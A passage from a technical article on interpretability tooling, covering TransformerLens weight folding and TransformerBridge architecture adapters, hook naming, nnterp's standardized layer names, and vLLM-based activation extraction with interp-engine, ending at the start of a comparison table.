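| No normalization weights in the file | Skips folding, on the assumption that someone has already done it |
| 16-bit weights | Recommends loading without processing, but processes the weights anyway |
| OLMo 3 | No check |
| Attention sinks | No check |

Shortformer models add position vectors to the input of the queries and keys after the normalization, so folding γ into W_Q would scale those vectors too. Folding is mathematically possible for mixture-of-experts models, although the library warns that it isn't. The library would have to fold γ into the router and into the input matrices of every expert.

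The OLMo 2 check compares the architecture's name with a single string. OLMo 3 normalizes its layers' outputs the same way but has a different name, so the check doesn't detect it. Anyone loading OLMo 3 should set `fold_ln` and `center_writing_weights` to false.

The loader doesn't check for RMSNorm before centering what the model writes. It passes the request on to a class called ProcessWeights, whose documentation gives no condition for that step. A researcher can see what happened in a particular model from its embedding matrix:

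```python
model.W_E.mean(dim=-1).abs().max()
```

If this is practically zero, the library has centered the matrix, which would be wrong for Llama.

Three of the checks, for capped logits, OLMo 2 and Shortformer, are in `from_pretrained`. They don't run when `process_weights_` processes a model after loading. A researcher who loads Gemma 2 without processing and later calls `process_weights_` should therefore pass `center_unembed=False`. The method always turns on value-bias folding and has no option to disable it.

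The warning about 16-bit weights exists because folding multiplies weights that the model developers had already rounded, then rounds the products again. In the bfloat16 format, each rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. Each error is small and leaves the matrix shapes unchanged, but the errors occur in every matrix that reads the residual stream. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module provides tests that run each processing step alone and in combination, which helps identify the step responsible when a processed model disagrees with the original.

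### Attributing logits to components

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward layer. It is the main reason to process the weights. In a processed GPT-2, the final residual stream is a sum of outputs c, one for each component, and the logit of token t is

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c c \cdot w_t \;+\; b_t$$

where w_t is the token's column in the folded unembedding matrix, b_t is a constant and σ is the number by which the final normalization divides. Each term in the sum is one component's contribution.

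Without folding, the same calculation can give the wrong sign. Suppose a component writes (1, −1), and the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens differ by (2, 1). The dot product is 1, so the component seems to favor the first token. But if the final normalization has γ = (2, 5), the model actually uses (4, 5), and the dot product is −1. The documentation for `tokens_to_residual_directions`, the library's function for looking up a token's unembedding vector, includes a warning about this. The warning matters more in version 3 because TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the researcher asks for processing.

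The formula also needs σ. In HookedTransformer, `ln_final.hook_scale` holds σ as one number per token. In TransformerBridge, however, TransformerLens lists `hook_scale` for the normalizations inside the blocks as another name for the normalization's output, which has d_model numbers per token. Dividing by that output would give a wrong result, so printing the shape first is a useful check.

Processing can't remove the division by σ, which depends on all the components together. In Gemma 2, attribution to single heads also involves a second division, in the output normalization. Researchers usually treat these divisors as fixed, which works well for components that make up a small part of the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes neurons for which this approximation fails. These "entropy neurons" write in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores,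 so their direct contribution to every logit is zero. But they make the residual stream vector longer, which increases σ and shrinks all the logits, so the model becomes less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. If σ doubles, logits of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and the first token goes from 7.4 times as likely as the second to 2.7 times.

The same work tested attribution patching on GPT-2 small and on a version of it with layer normalization removed. Attribution patching uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of replacing an activation. The estimates were no more accurate without layer normalization, which suggests that the softmax and the feed-forward layers cause most of the error.

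### Activations that no longer match the original

A processed GPT-2 gives the same probabilities as the original, apart from rounding, but many of its activations are different:

| Activation | Effect of the default processing |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, residual stream, `hook_attn_out`, `hook_mlp_out` | Each vector loses its mean |
| Output of a normalization | Lacks γ and β |
| Queries, keys, attention patterns, feed-forward neurons | None |
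| Values and `hook_z` | Lack a constant vector |
| Logits | All shift by the same amount at a given position |

Researchers checking a processed model's outputs against Hugging Face's should therefore compare log-probabilities or differences between logits rather than raw logits. A classifier trained on the original model's residual stream can also give different answers on the processed model's, because it may have learned to use the mean. `from_pretrained_no_processing` avoids both problems by skipping all the processing steps.

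Changing activations can also have different effects in the processed and unprocessed models, even though the two make the same predictions when left intact. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a token's logit, of which 0.5 comes from its value bias. Setting `hook_z` to zero in the unprocessed model removes the full 2.0. In the processed model, the same experiment removes only 1.5, because the 0.5 has moved to the layer's output bias. The 1.5 better measures what the head moved between tokens, but researchers who report either number should say which weights they used.

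## Wrapping the Hugging Face model with an architecture adapter

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, HookedTransformer required someone to rewrite the forward pass of every new architecture, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug. Larson reports that the number of open requests for specific models kept growing in the meantime.

Bryce Meyer, the maintainer before Larson, designed TransformerBridge to avoid this work. In 2025, a proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months of development. It promised that researchers would be able to load any PyTorch model by configuring one file. Coverage has grown quickly since then:

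| Version | Architectures | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.x | roughly two dozen families at 2.0 | about 200 |
| 3.0 beta | not stated | almost 5,000 |
| 3.0 (April 17, 2026) | 48 | 9,000 |
| Summer 2026 | more than 140 families | more than 15,000 |

The last row comes from TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, which is the project's README and update log. The project counts a model as "supported" if its architecture has an adapter, even if no one has run that model. After an update in July 2026, it listed 15,585 supported models and had verified 1,109 of them, or about 7%. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status.

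### The three parts of an adapter

An adapter is a Python class for one Hugging Face architecture. TransformerLens requires it to define configuration attributes, a component mapping and weight conversions.

**Configuration attributes.** The library reads dimensions such as d_model from Hugging Face's configuration. The adapter adds what that configuration doesn't specify. For Llama, the main lines are:

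```python
self.cfg.normalization_type = "RMS"
self.cfg.uses_rms_norm = True
self.cfg.final_rms = True
self.cfg.positional_embedding_type = "rotary"
self.cfg.gated_mlp = True
```

In HookedTransformer, settings like these select the formulas for the forward pass. TransformerBridge gets most formulas from Hugging Face's code, so it uses the settings mainly for weight processing and the steps it recomputes itself. The second line repeats the first, but the specification requires both.

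**Component mapping.** This part tells the library which Hugging Face module plays which canonical role. Each entry has a canonical name, a class that determines which hook points the component gets, and the module's path in the Hugging Face model:

```python
"ln_final": RMSNormalizationBridge(name="model.norm", ...)
```

Llama's adapter has these entries, with everything from `ln1` to `out` nested inside `blocks`:

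| Canonical name | Hugging Face module | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | EmbeddingBridge |
| `rotary_emb` | `model.rotary_emb` | RotaryEmbeddingBridge |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | BlockBridge |
| `ln1`, `ln2` | `input_layernorm`, `post_attention_layernorm` | RMSNormalizationBridge |
| `attn` | `self_attn` | PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge |
| `q`, `k`, `v`, `o` (inside `attn`) | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj`, `o_proj` | LinearBridge |
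| `mlp` | `mlp` | GatedMLPBridge |
| `gate`, `in`, `out` (inside `mlp`) | `gate_proj`, `up_proj`, `down_proj` | LinearBridge |
| `ln_final` | `model.norm` | RMSNormalizationBridge |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | UnembeddingBridge |

The library copies the `blocks` entry for each block in the model, and the paths inside the entry are relative to that block. `rotary_emb` is outside the blocks because Llama has one rotary module for the whole model. The entry for `attn` specifies that Llama's attention layer needs a mask and position embeddings as inputs.

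To find a module, the library follows the entries from the outside in. For `blocks.5.attn.q`, it goes to `model.layers`, takes element 5, and follows `self_attn` and `q_proj`. TransformerLens' adapter base class also translates weight names, so `blocks.5.attn.W_Q` becomes `model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj.weight`.

**Weight conversions.** These rules reshape the weights into the canonical form. For a model with separate query, key, value and output matrices, the adapter can call a ready-made function that supplies all four. In Llama 3 8B, they do the following:

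| Weight | Rule | Published shape | Canonical shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | `(n h) m -> n m h` | [4096, 4096] | [32, 4096, 128] |
| Keys, values | `(n h) m -> n m h` | [1024, 4096] | [8, 4096, 128] |
| Output | `m (n h) -> n h m` | [4096, 4096] | [32, 128, 4096] |

In this notation, n is the number of heads, h is d_head and m is d_model. The parentheses mean that a single dimension contains both the heads and the coordinates within each head. The first rule splits that dimension and puts the heads first.

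Hugging Face's code runs on the published shapes, so a mistake in these rules only matters when the library processes the weights. The first adapter for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had no rules for the attention biases. Its outputs matched Hugging Face's exactly before weight processing, but processing changed the log-probabilities by up to 0.03. Adding the rules reduced the difference to less than a millionth. The same omission in the adapter for GLM made weight processing crash, according to TransformerLens' update log.

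### What changes for GPT-2

The GPT-2 adapter has the same outline but uses different classes:

| Part | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | RotaryEmbeddingBridge | PosEmbedBridge |
| Normalization | RMSNormalizationBridge | NormalizationBridge |
| Attention | PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge, with `q`, `k`, `v` and `o` | JointQKVAttentionBridge, with `qkv` and `o` |
| Feed-forward | GatedMLPBridge, with `gate`, `in` and `out` | MLPBridge, with `in` and `out` |

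Its configuration attributes change to match: "LN" for the normalization, "standard" for the position embeddings, and false for `final_rms` and `gated_mlp`. The mapping uses the name `c_proj` for both the attention output and the feed-forward output, which causes no conflict because each path is relative to the component that contains it.

The adapter lists only the joint matrix, `c_attn`. When the model loads, JointQKVAttentionBridge splits this matrix into three new linear layers, `q`, `k` and `v`, which the attention layer then uses instead of `c_attn`. TransformerLens' model structure page lists a hook point for the joint matrix's output, `attn.qkv.hook_out`, but in the May 2026 source code nothing passes through it. A function attached there would never run, so researchers should use `attn.q.hook_out` and its counterparts for `k` and `v` instead.

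Other models with a joint matrix need their own splitting function. CodeGen's matrix, for example, has four sections, each containing queries, then values, then keys. According to the TransformerLens documentation, GPTBigCode has many query heads but only one key head and one value head, so its matrix splits into one large part and two small ones.

### How hooks get into the running model

Once Hugging Face's library has loaded the model, TransformerBridge goes through the mapping and replaces each listed module with a wrapper that contains the original. In simplified form, a wrapper does this:

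```python
def forward(self, x):
    x = self.hook_in(x)
    y = self.original_component(x)
    return self.hook_out(y)
```

When Hugging Face's code for a block calls `self.mlp(x)`, it now calls the wrapper, which passes the input and output through hook points. The bridge then collects all the hook points, registers their full names and adds the old names as aliases.

Hugging Face's code still controls the loop over the blocks, so TransformerBridge can't start a run in the middle of the model. HookedTransformer does this with its `start_at_layer` option, which saves computation when an experiment changes block 20 a thousand times, because blocks 0 to 19 give the same result each time. TransformerBridge raises an error if this option is used. According to TransformerLens, supporting it would require either modifying Hugging Face's internals or skipping layers in a way that corrupts the model's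 state. TransformerBridge can still stop a run early with `stop_at_layer`.

The simple wrapper is enough for embeddings and linear layers, but not for attention scores, which exist only inside Hugging Face's attention function. For GPT-2, TransformerLens' joint attention class therefore computes attention itself. It gets the queries, keys and values from the three new linear layers, includes any stored keys and values from earlier tokens, and passes the scores and the attention pattern through their usual hook points. Finally, it applies Hugging Face's original output matrix.

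Hugging Face's attention function never runs. The bridge copies some of that function's options, such as one that computes the attention scores in 32-bit precision, but the developers have to know which options matter.

The bridge's attention code has mishandled some architectures. For rotary models, it always paired each coordinate in the first half with one in the second half, as Llama does. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs adjacent coordinates instead, so the bridge's logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. Microsoft's BitNet normalizes the attention result just before the output matrix, and the bridge left out that step, which changed the logits by hundreds. TransformerLens has fixed both errors, but wrapping the Hugging Face model was supposed to prevent errors of this kind.

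A third error affected every model with dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some numbers to zero. The wrappers stayed in training mode, so the recomputed attention applied dropout during ordinary runs, and the same prompt could give different results. Most published models have a dropout rate of zero, which hid the problem until someone tested a small version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS with a rate of 0.1.

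For more unusual models, the adapter can use Hugging Face's own attention code. The adapter for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small teaching model, does this because nanochat normalizes queries and keys after applying rotary embeddings, while the bridge's code normalizes them before. The Llama 4 adapter does it because the model has several unusual features, including some layers without rotary embeddings. In both cases, researchers can still read and change the outputs of the query, key and value matrices, but they can't change the attention scores.

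### Old and new hook names

HookedTransformer's hook names follow no single pattern. In TransformerBridge, each component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so a researcher who knows the component names can work out most of the hook names:

| HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|
| `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` |
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` | `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in` |
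| `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` |
| `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |

The third row applies to blocks like GPT-2's and follows the code, not the documentation page that wrongly gives `attn.hook_out`.

The old names remain as aliases for the same hook points. An alias can have several possible targets, and the library uses the first that exists. For `hook_embed`, it uses the normalization directly after the embedding if there is one, as in BLOOM, and otherwise the embedding itself. For `hook_pos_embed`, it first looks for a table of position vectors and then for the rotary module, as the source code in TransformerLens' bridge module shows. In GPT-2, adding `hook_embed` and `hook_pos_embed` gives the residual stream at the start of the first block,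 but in Llama, `hook_pos_embed` refers to sines and cosines, so adding them to the embedding makes no sense.

Some old names refer to a different point than the most similar new name. In compatibility mode, `hook_attn_in` receives the residual stream before normalization, while `attn.hook_in` receives the normalized vector, because that is what Hugging Face's block passes to its attention layer. Doubling the vector at `hook_attn_in` has practically no effect, because the normalization undoes it. Ignoring biases, doubling the vector at `attn.hook_in` doubles the queries, keys and values, so the attention scores become four times as large.

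Larson expects the aliases to last through all 3.x versions but may remove them in version 4.0, so new code should use the new names. Short model names such as "gpt2" still work but produce a warning. The full name of "gpt2" is "openai-community/gpt2".

### Moving a script from HookedTransformer

For a simple script, only the loading code changes:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

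bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The last line applies the folding and centering that HookedTransformer did by default. With `no_processing=True`, it enables the old names without changing the weights.

If a researcher forgets this line, the script will probably still run. The generated text, the most likely next token and the average loss stay the same, so a quick test of the model's predictions won't reveal the mistake. But it does affect analyses that combine activations with weights.

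One example is the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of an earlier block to find out which token the model would predict at that point. A script for HookedTransformer might only center and rescale the vector before multiplying by `W_U`, because the library has already folded the learned scale γ into that matrix. Suppose the rescaled vector is (1, −1) and γ is (1, 4), and that the published unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for token A and (1, 0) for token B:

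| | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| With γ folded into `W_U` | −1 | 1 |
| With the published `W_U` | 2 | 1 |

The correct prediction is B, but the script outputs A without compatibility mode. Calling `bridge.ln_final` and then `bridge.unembed` avoids the problem, because these components apply γ whether or not the library has folded it.

Probes trained on HookedTransformer's processed activations can also give different answers without compatibility mode.

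Compatibility mode can also be the cause of an error. Arcee's Trinity models normalize the outputs of their layers as well as the inputs. When TransformerLens first folded the normalization weights of the 6-billion-parameter version, the model's loss rose from 2.34 to 10.87. The adapter now blocks that step. Comparing the loss before and after the call takes three lines:

```python
before = bridge(text, return_type="loss")
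bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
after = bridge(text, return_type="loss")
```

By default, `run_with_cache` adds a beginning-of-text token to a prompt, but `generate` follows the tokenizer's default, even if the researcher sets `prepend_bos`. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no such token, so a researcher who generates text from a prompt and then caches activations for the same prompt would be studying a slightly different input, with every position shifted by one. Passing `return_cache=True` to `generate` avoids this by caching the exact sequence that the model produced.

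### State-space and multimodal models

Wrapping also lets TransformerBridge load models that don't fit HookedTransformer's single layout. Mamba, for example, is a state-space model that has no attention and instead carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code for Mamba and adds hook points to the main projections inside each block, such as `in_proj` and `out_proj`. For Mamba-2, a separate function calculates a matrix of how much each token influences later ones, and researchers can compare this matrix with attention patterns.

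Hybrid models use attention in some blocks and a state-space layer or another substitute in others. Code that assumes every block has an `attn` component fails on these models. `bridge.blocks_with("attn")` returns only the blocks that have one, along with their original numbers. The QK and OV shortcuts also skip blocks without attention, so the third matrix in the result may belong to block 11 instead of block 2.

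In April 2026, Larson described the first state-space adapters as rough proofs of concept. According to an earlier version of the TransformerLens README, the project's tests for new adapters didn't cover state-space models, but they do now.

Multimodal models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3 have an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output to the width of the residual stream, and an ordinary language model. The adapter mostly adds entries for the encoder and projector and uses a longer path prefix for the language model's modules. The researcher passes the image to the bridge as `pixel_values`.

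Qwen3-VL places image features at the start of the language model and adds more of them to the residual stream between the early blocks. Hugging Face's code adds them in its loop over the blocks, outside any module, so the addition has no hook point. At image tokens, the output of one block can therefore differ from the input of the next, and the residual stream contains more than the initial embedding plus the outputs of the layers. Researchers can still read the added features where the model computes them.

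### The costs of wrapping

A small set of general components was originally meant to cover most architectures. The adapter specification now lists 29 component classes, three of them only for BLOOM, and the list doesn't include ParallelBlockBridge or MLABlockBridge. Each class adds code to maintain, and some attention classes are partial reimplementations.

Closely related models now take little work to add. The adapter for NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 reuses the one for Qwen2-Audio unchanged, because the two models have identical module paths. Six translation, summarization and dialogue models related to BART share one adapter with five settings, which reduced their code from 948 lines to 282. HookedTransformer could also reuse code for related models, but supporting a model with even one new formula meant changing the shared forward pass, which could break other models.

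Version 3.0 dropped the loading options `n_devices`, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` and `n_ctx`. The migration guide still describes `n_devices` and `n_ctx` as removed, but the current API documentation includes them again. Without `first_n_layers`, researchers who study the early blocks of a large model on a small computer can save computation with `stop_at_layer`, but the bridge still has to load all the weights.

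In return, researchers get options from Hugging Face's library. They can pass in a model they have already loaded, such as one with its weights compressed to 4 bits, or split a model across several GPUs with `device_map`. HookedTransformer could build small models from scratch for toy experiments. Hugging Face's library has no direct equivalent, so TransformerLens added its own small transformer, which `boot_native` loads.

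An adapter can stop working when Hugging Face renames a module or changes how it loads models. For example, version 5 of Transformers creates a model with empty placeholders and then fills in the published weights. Baichuan's tables of sines and cosines aren't among those weights, so they contain garbage until Baichuan's adapter recalculates them, which it has to do before anyone uses the model. Another adapter modifies the activation function in Apertus because the original code tries to read a number from a placeholder.

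Code that works in ordinary use can also conflict with hook points. Hugging Face's Falcon block adds the attention output to the feed-forward output in place, which overwrites a tensor that has just passed through `mlp.hook_out`. This causes errors when a researcher uses hooks to read gradients, so the adapter replaces the operation with an out-of-place addition.

A name mismatch alone can prevent a model from loading. TransformerLens had an adapter for MPT models under the name `MPTForCausalLM`, which the original files used. Files for Hugging Face's own version use `MptForCausalLM`, so the bridge rejected all of them as unsupported. The existing test missed the mismatch because it built the model directly, without looking up the name.

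Some models come with their own Python code instead of using an implementation in Transformers. Loading them requires `trust_remote_code=True`, which runs that code on the researcher's computer. HookedTransformer used only its own code for the forward pass, which gave researchers more control over what they ran.

Despite these drawbacks, the maintainers intend to keep only the bridge. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* states that HookedTransformer will keep working throughout the 3.x versions and be removed in the next major version.

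### Adapters written with AI

In the April announcement, Larson described plans for a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. Fully automating the work was a possible long-term goal. By summer, an update had added dozens of adapters in commits that list Claude Fable 5 as a co-author.

This task suits an AI system because it can check the wrapped model's output against that of the original Hugging Face model. The commits record such a comparison for nearly every new adapter, and many of these comparisons showed no difference. The work also uncovered errors in older code. For example, while adding GLM-4.7-Flash, Claude and the maintainers found that the bridge's class for DeepSeek-style attention read the setting for the rotary pairing but never applied it.

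Large models were harder to check because the tests ran on ordinary processors in 32-bit precision, which limited them to about 10 billion parameters. For larger models, the commits often used a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights. Such a test can miss real errors. The tiny version of Trinity passed every test, but the problem with folding appeared only in the 6-billion-parameter model.

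Matching outputs are also weak evidence that an adapter's names are correct when Hugging Face's code does the computation. Suppose an adapter swaps `gate_proj` and `up_proj`. Hugging Face's feed-forward layer still uses each matrix correctly, so the output matches exactly, but `mlp.gate` now refers to the linear term. In HookedTransformer, the same mistake would change the model's predictions. An adapter's author, human or AI, therefore has to read the original code to find out what each module does.

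## Renaming layers and serving engines

Researchers who don't need every activation inside a head can standardize models with much less code than TransformerBridge uses. nnterp runs the Hugging Face model and gives its main parts common names. interp-engine adds standard hook points to a serving engine, a program built to answer many users' requests at once.

### Tracing with NNsight

nnterp builds on NNsight, a library by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues that reads and changes activations in any PyTorch model. The researcher writes the experiment inside a `with` block, as if the activations already existed. This example follows the documentation of NNsight. It sets the output of GPT-2's first block to zero and saves the output of block 6:

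```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    resid = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
```

NNsight runs these lines alongside the forward pass. It applies the change when the model finishes block 0, then lets the model continue to block 6. The lines have to follow the order of the computation because the script can't change block 0 after it has read block 6.

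NNsight keeps each model's own module names. This script fails on Llama, where the list of blocks is at `model.model.layers`.

### The rename table

nnterp solves this by giving NNsight a table of old and new names. For GPT-2, Dumas lists these:

| GPT-2's name | nnterp's name |
|---|---|
| `transformer` | `model` |
| `h` | `layers` |
| `attn` | `self_attn` |
| `transformer.ln_f` | `ln_final` |

Another entry moves `model.layers` to the top level as `layers`, so researchers can access both GPT-2's and Llama's blocks at `model.layers`, where `model` is the nnterp object. Llama's blocks need only this move, because nnterp's names mostly follow Llama's. The original names still work.

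Renaming doesn't change what a module returns. `model.layers[5].output` is a tensor in some architectures and a tuple in others, which is the difference that caused silent bugs after Transformers 4.54. nnterp therefore checks which type the blocks return and provides `layers_output`, which always reads or replaces the tensor itself. Attention and feed-forward layers have the same kind of accessor:

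```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
    attn_out = model.attentions_output[5].save()
    model.mlps_output[5] = model.mlps_output[5] * 0
    resid = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

This script also runs on Llama and Gemma if the researcher changes the model's name.

nnterp can also skip blocks, which TransformerBridge can't. nnterp's *Documentation* describes a method, `skip_layers`, that takes a range of blocks and a tensor to use as their output. To start runs at block 20, a researcher can save the output of block 19 once and skip blocks 0 to 19 from then on. This wouldn't work in a model like Gemma 4 if a later block needed the keys and values of a skipped one.

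### Attention patterns from a local variable

The attention pattern is a local variable in Hugging Face's code, so nnterp reads it with NNsight's `source` feature, which gives access to the individual steps inside a module's forward function. nnterp looks for the step that produces the pattern, typically just after dropout.

The researcher has to load the model with `enable_attention_probs=True`, which switches it to eager attention. Unlike the pattern that Hugging Face returns at the end of a run, this one can still be changed. The following code stops every head in block 5 from attending to the first token:

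```python
with model.trace("The cat sat on the mat"):
    pattern = model.attention_probabilities[5]
    pattern[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0
    pattern /= pattern.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The `1:` leaves out the first token's row. A similar example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets the whole column to zero. That leaves the first token with nothing to attend to, so the division gives undefined values. In the next block, every later token computes a score with the first token's key, so the undefined values spread to the whole prompt.

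Each architecture needs its own function to find the attention pattern. Some models may also change the pattern after nnterp reads it but before using it. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* recommends calling `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` to see the exact location.

### Where nnterp's names stop

nnterp has no standard access to queries, keys, values, the hidden units of the feed-forward layer or the router's logits. Dumas lists all of these as future work, and access to queries, keys and values is still on the to-do list for version 1.3.0. Until then, researchers have to use the original names below the level of the attention layer:

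```python
# GPT-2: queries, keys and values together
qkv = model.layers[5].self_attn.c_attn.output.save()

# Llama: queries only
q = model.layers[5].self_attn.q_proj.output.save()
```

The script also has to split GPT-2's output into three parts and both models' outputs into heads. TransformerBridge's adapters contain the information needed for these splits, but nnterp's rename table doesn't.

The same standard name can also refer to different steps of the computation in different models. In GPT-2, adding `layers_input[5]` and `attentions_output[5]` gives x_mid, the residual stream between attention and the feed-forward layer. In Gemma 2, the same sum does not give x_mid, because `attentions_output` is the vector before the output normalization. nnterp has no standard names for the normalizations inside a block, so a script for Gemma 2 has to use the Hugging Face names.

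The number of supported architectures isn't entirely clear. Dumas's abstract gives 16 families and a later section gives 21, while the appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests. BLOOM and Gemma 3 each appear with two classes, which explains some of the difference. The page for version 1.3.0 gives no newer number. Attention patterns were not yet available for four of the 26 classes: gpt-oss, DBRX, StableLM and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen2. The list leaves out GPT-NeoX, the architecture Pythia uses, so researchers who work with Pythia should run nnterp's tests on it first.

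Adding an architecture takes little work. According to nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model*, the researcher fills in a `RenameConfig`, which lists the model's names for parts such as the blocks, the attention layer and the final normalization. Accessing attention patterns requires a separate function.

### Why hooks are difficult in a serving engine

Hugging Face's code is slow for large experiments, such as collecting activations from millions of tokens. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, has its own code for each model and runs much faster, but several of the methods that make it fast interfere with hooks.

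**Mixed batches.** vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, so a hook receives activations from different prompts at once. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, has to separate them by request before it can return them or add a vector to the right prompt.

To save time, vLLM records its sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for later tokens. The replay doesn't run the model's Python code, so an ordinary PyTorch hook doesn't fire during replay. A tool can either turn off recording, which slows generation, or record an extra operation that copies the activation to a fixed place in memory.

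For models like Llama, vLLM combines the addition to the residual stream with the next normalization. A block therefore returns two tensors, the output of its feed-forward layer and the residual stream after attention (x_mid), and the next block adds them. If the residual stream enters a block as 1, attention adds 2 and the feed-forward layer adds 6, Hugging Face's block returns 9, but vLLM's returns 6 and 3. A script that takes the first element of vLLM's output would get the feed-forward layer's contribution, 6, instead of the full residual stream, 9.

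Some experiments also need to read and change the model's activations in the same run. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a serving system for interpretability, gives conditional steering as an example. The system compares an activation at one layer with a stored vector and, if they match, adds another vector at a later layer to make the model refuse. An engine that only returns activations after the run can't do this.

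vLLM's built-in extraction returns only the residual stream at selected layers. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares it with the project's own tool, DMI, on Qwen3-4B. vLLM returned 37 tensors per request, one for the embedding and one for each of the 36 blocks. DMI also captured queries, keys, values, each head's result z, and the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers and normalizations. Its list doesn't include attention scores or patterns, which vLLM's fused attention never stores in full.

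Extracting many activations also produces a lot of data. Qwen3-4B's residual stream has 2,560 numbers, so 37 tensors at two bytes per number take up about 190 kB per token, or 1.6 GB for 8,192 tokens. Steering has much less overhead because it only adds a vector. IBM's *vLLM Hook* reports a test on Phi-3-mini in which steering took about 25 seconds with Hugging Face's code and 2.7 seconds with vLLM. Without steering, vLLM took practically the same time.

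In mixture-of-experts models, even the router's choices can be inaccessible. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes two ways to record them. If routing is a separate step, vLLM copies the selected experts' ID numbers right after it. If routing happens inside a fused GPU program, that program has to write out the ID numbers. Neither method records the experts' outputs or hidden units.

### interp-engine

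Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine on August 31, 2026. It uses vLLM by default and adds 34 standard points where researchers can read and change activations, with the same names for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The points include `resid_post`, for the residual stream after a block, and `attn`, for attention. GPT-2 can't use all 34 because some are for models with several residual streams. A diagram on the project's website shows where each point is in a given model and provides the code to load it.

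The speed figures come from interp-engine's developer. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) compares it with Hugging Face's Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. interp-engine ran Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's interpretability tools, about seven times as fast and produced the same outputs. Lin also reports more than 40 times the throughput. This figure is probably higher because throughput counts all the requests an engine processes at once, and vLLM is best at processing many requests together.

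These numbers don't show how interp-engine compares with other tools built on vLLM. IBM's test suggests that most of the gain over Transformers would come from vLLM itself. interp-engine adds access to more than the residual stream while keeping much of that speed. Its fastest mode, `vllm-static`, needs more GPU memory, and the project has a calculator that suggests a GPU for the model and the points a researcher wants to access.

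For very large models, this kind of engine may be the only practical choice. Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports that the job took one night.

### Models with several residual streams

The canonical form has one residual stream, but DeepSeek-V4 has four, in a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). According to Raschka, each token has four vectors, with 4,096 numbers each in the Flash version and 7,168 in the Pro version. The model starts by copying the token's embedding into all four vectors.

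Write X_s for stream s and F for an attention or feed-forward layer. The layer first combines the streams into one vector u, then adds its output back to all of them:

$$u = \sum_s a_s X_s, \qquad X_s' = \sum_t M_{st} X_t + b_s\, F(\text{RMSNorm}(u))$$

The weights a_s determine how much the layer reads from each stream, and b_s how much it writes to each. The matrix M mixes the streams. None of these numbers is negative, and each row and column of M sums to one.

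Suppose two streams have the values 3 and 1, and the layer reads half of each, so u = 2. Its output is 4. M combines 90% of each stream with 10% of the other, which gives 2.8 and 1.2. If the layer writes its output with weights 1 and 0.5, the streams end at 6.8 and 3.2.

Because the columns of M sum to one, mixing never changes the sum of the streams. In the example, the sum goes from 4 to 10, and the whole increase comes from the layer's output (1.5 × 4). The sum behaves much like an ordinary residual stream, and a library could name it `hook_resid_post`. But the layers don't read the sum. The next layer would get 6.8 if it read only the first stream and 3.2 if it read only the second. To show what a layer receives, a tool has to provide the separate streams, and preferably also u.

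Steering is also less predictable. Adding a vector v to every stream changes the next layer's input u by v times the sum of the weights a_s. These weights depend on the token, so the same vector can have a stronger effect on one token than on another.

A researcher can't choose one stream and ignore the rest. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao et al., 2026) found that a typical layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively uses only about two of the four streams, but the most important stream changes with depth. The streams mix mostly in the early layers.

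DeepSeek-V4.1 changes the design again. According to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving engine SGLang, each layer uses mixing weights that the previous layer computed. An edit to the streams between the two layers may therefore come too late to affect those weights.

V4.1's attention patterns would also need a new interpretation. After the first two layers, a query attends to the 128 most recent positions and up to 512 compressed ones. In layers 2 to 19, each compressed position represents a pair of tokens. Patterns from these layers would have some columns for single tokens and others for pairs, so a script written for one column per token would mislabel them.

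### Comparing the designs

| | TransformerBridge | nnterp | interp-engine |
|---|---|---|---|
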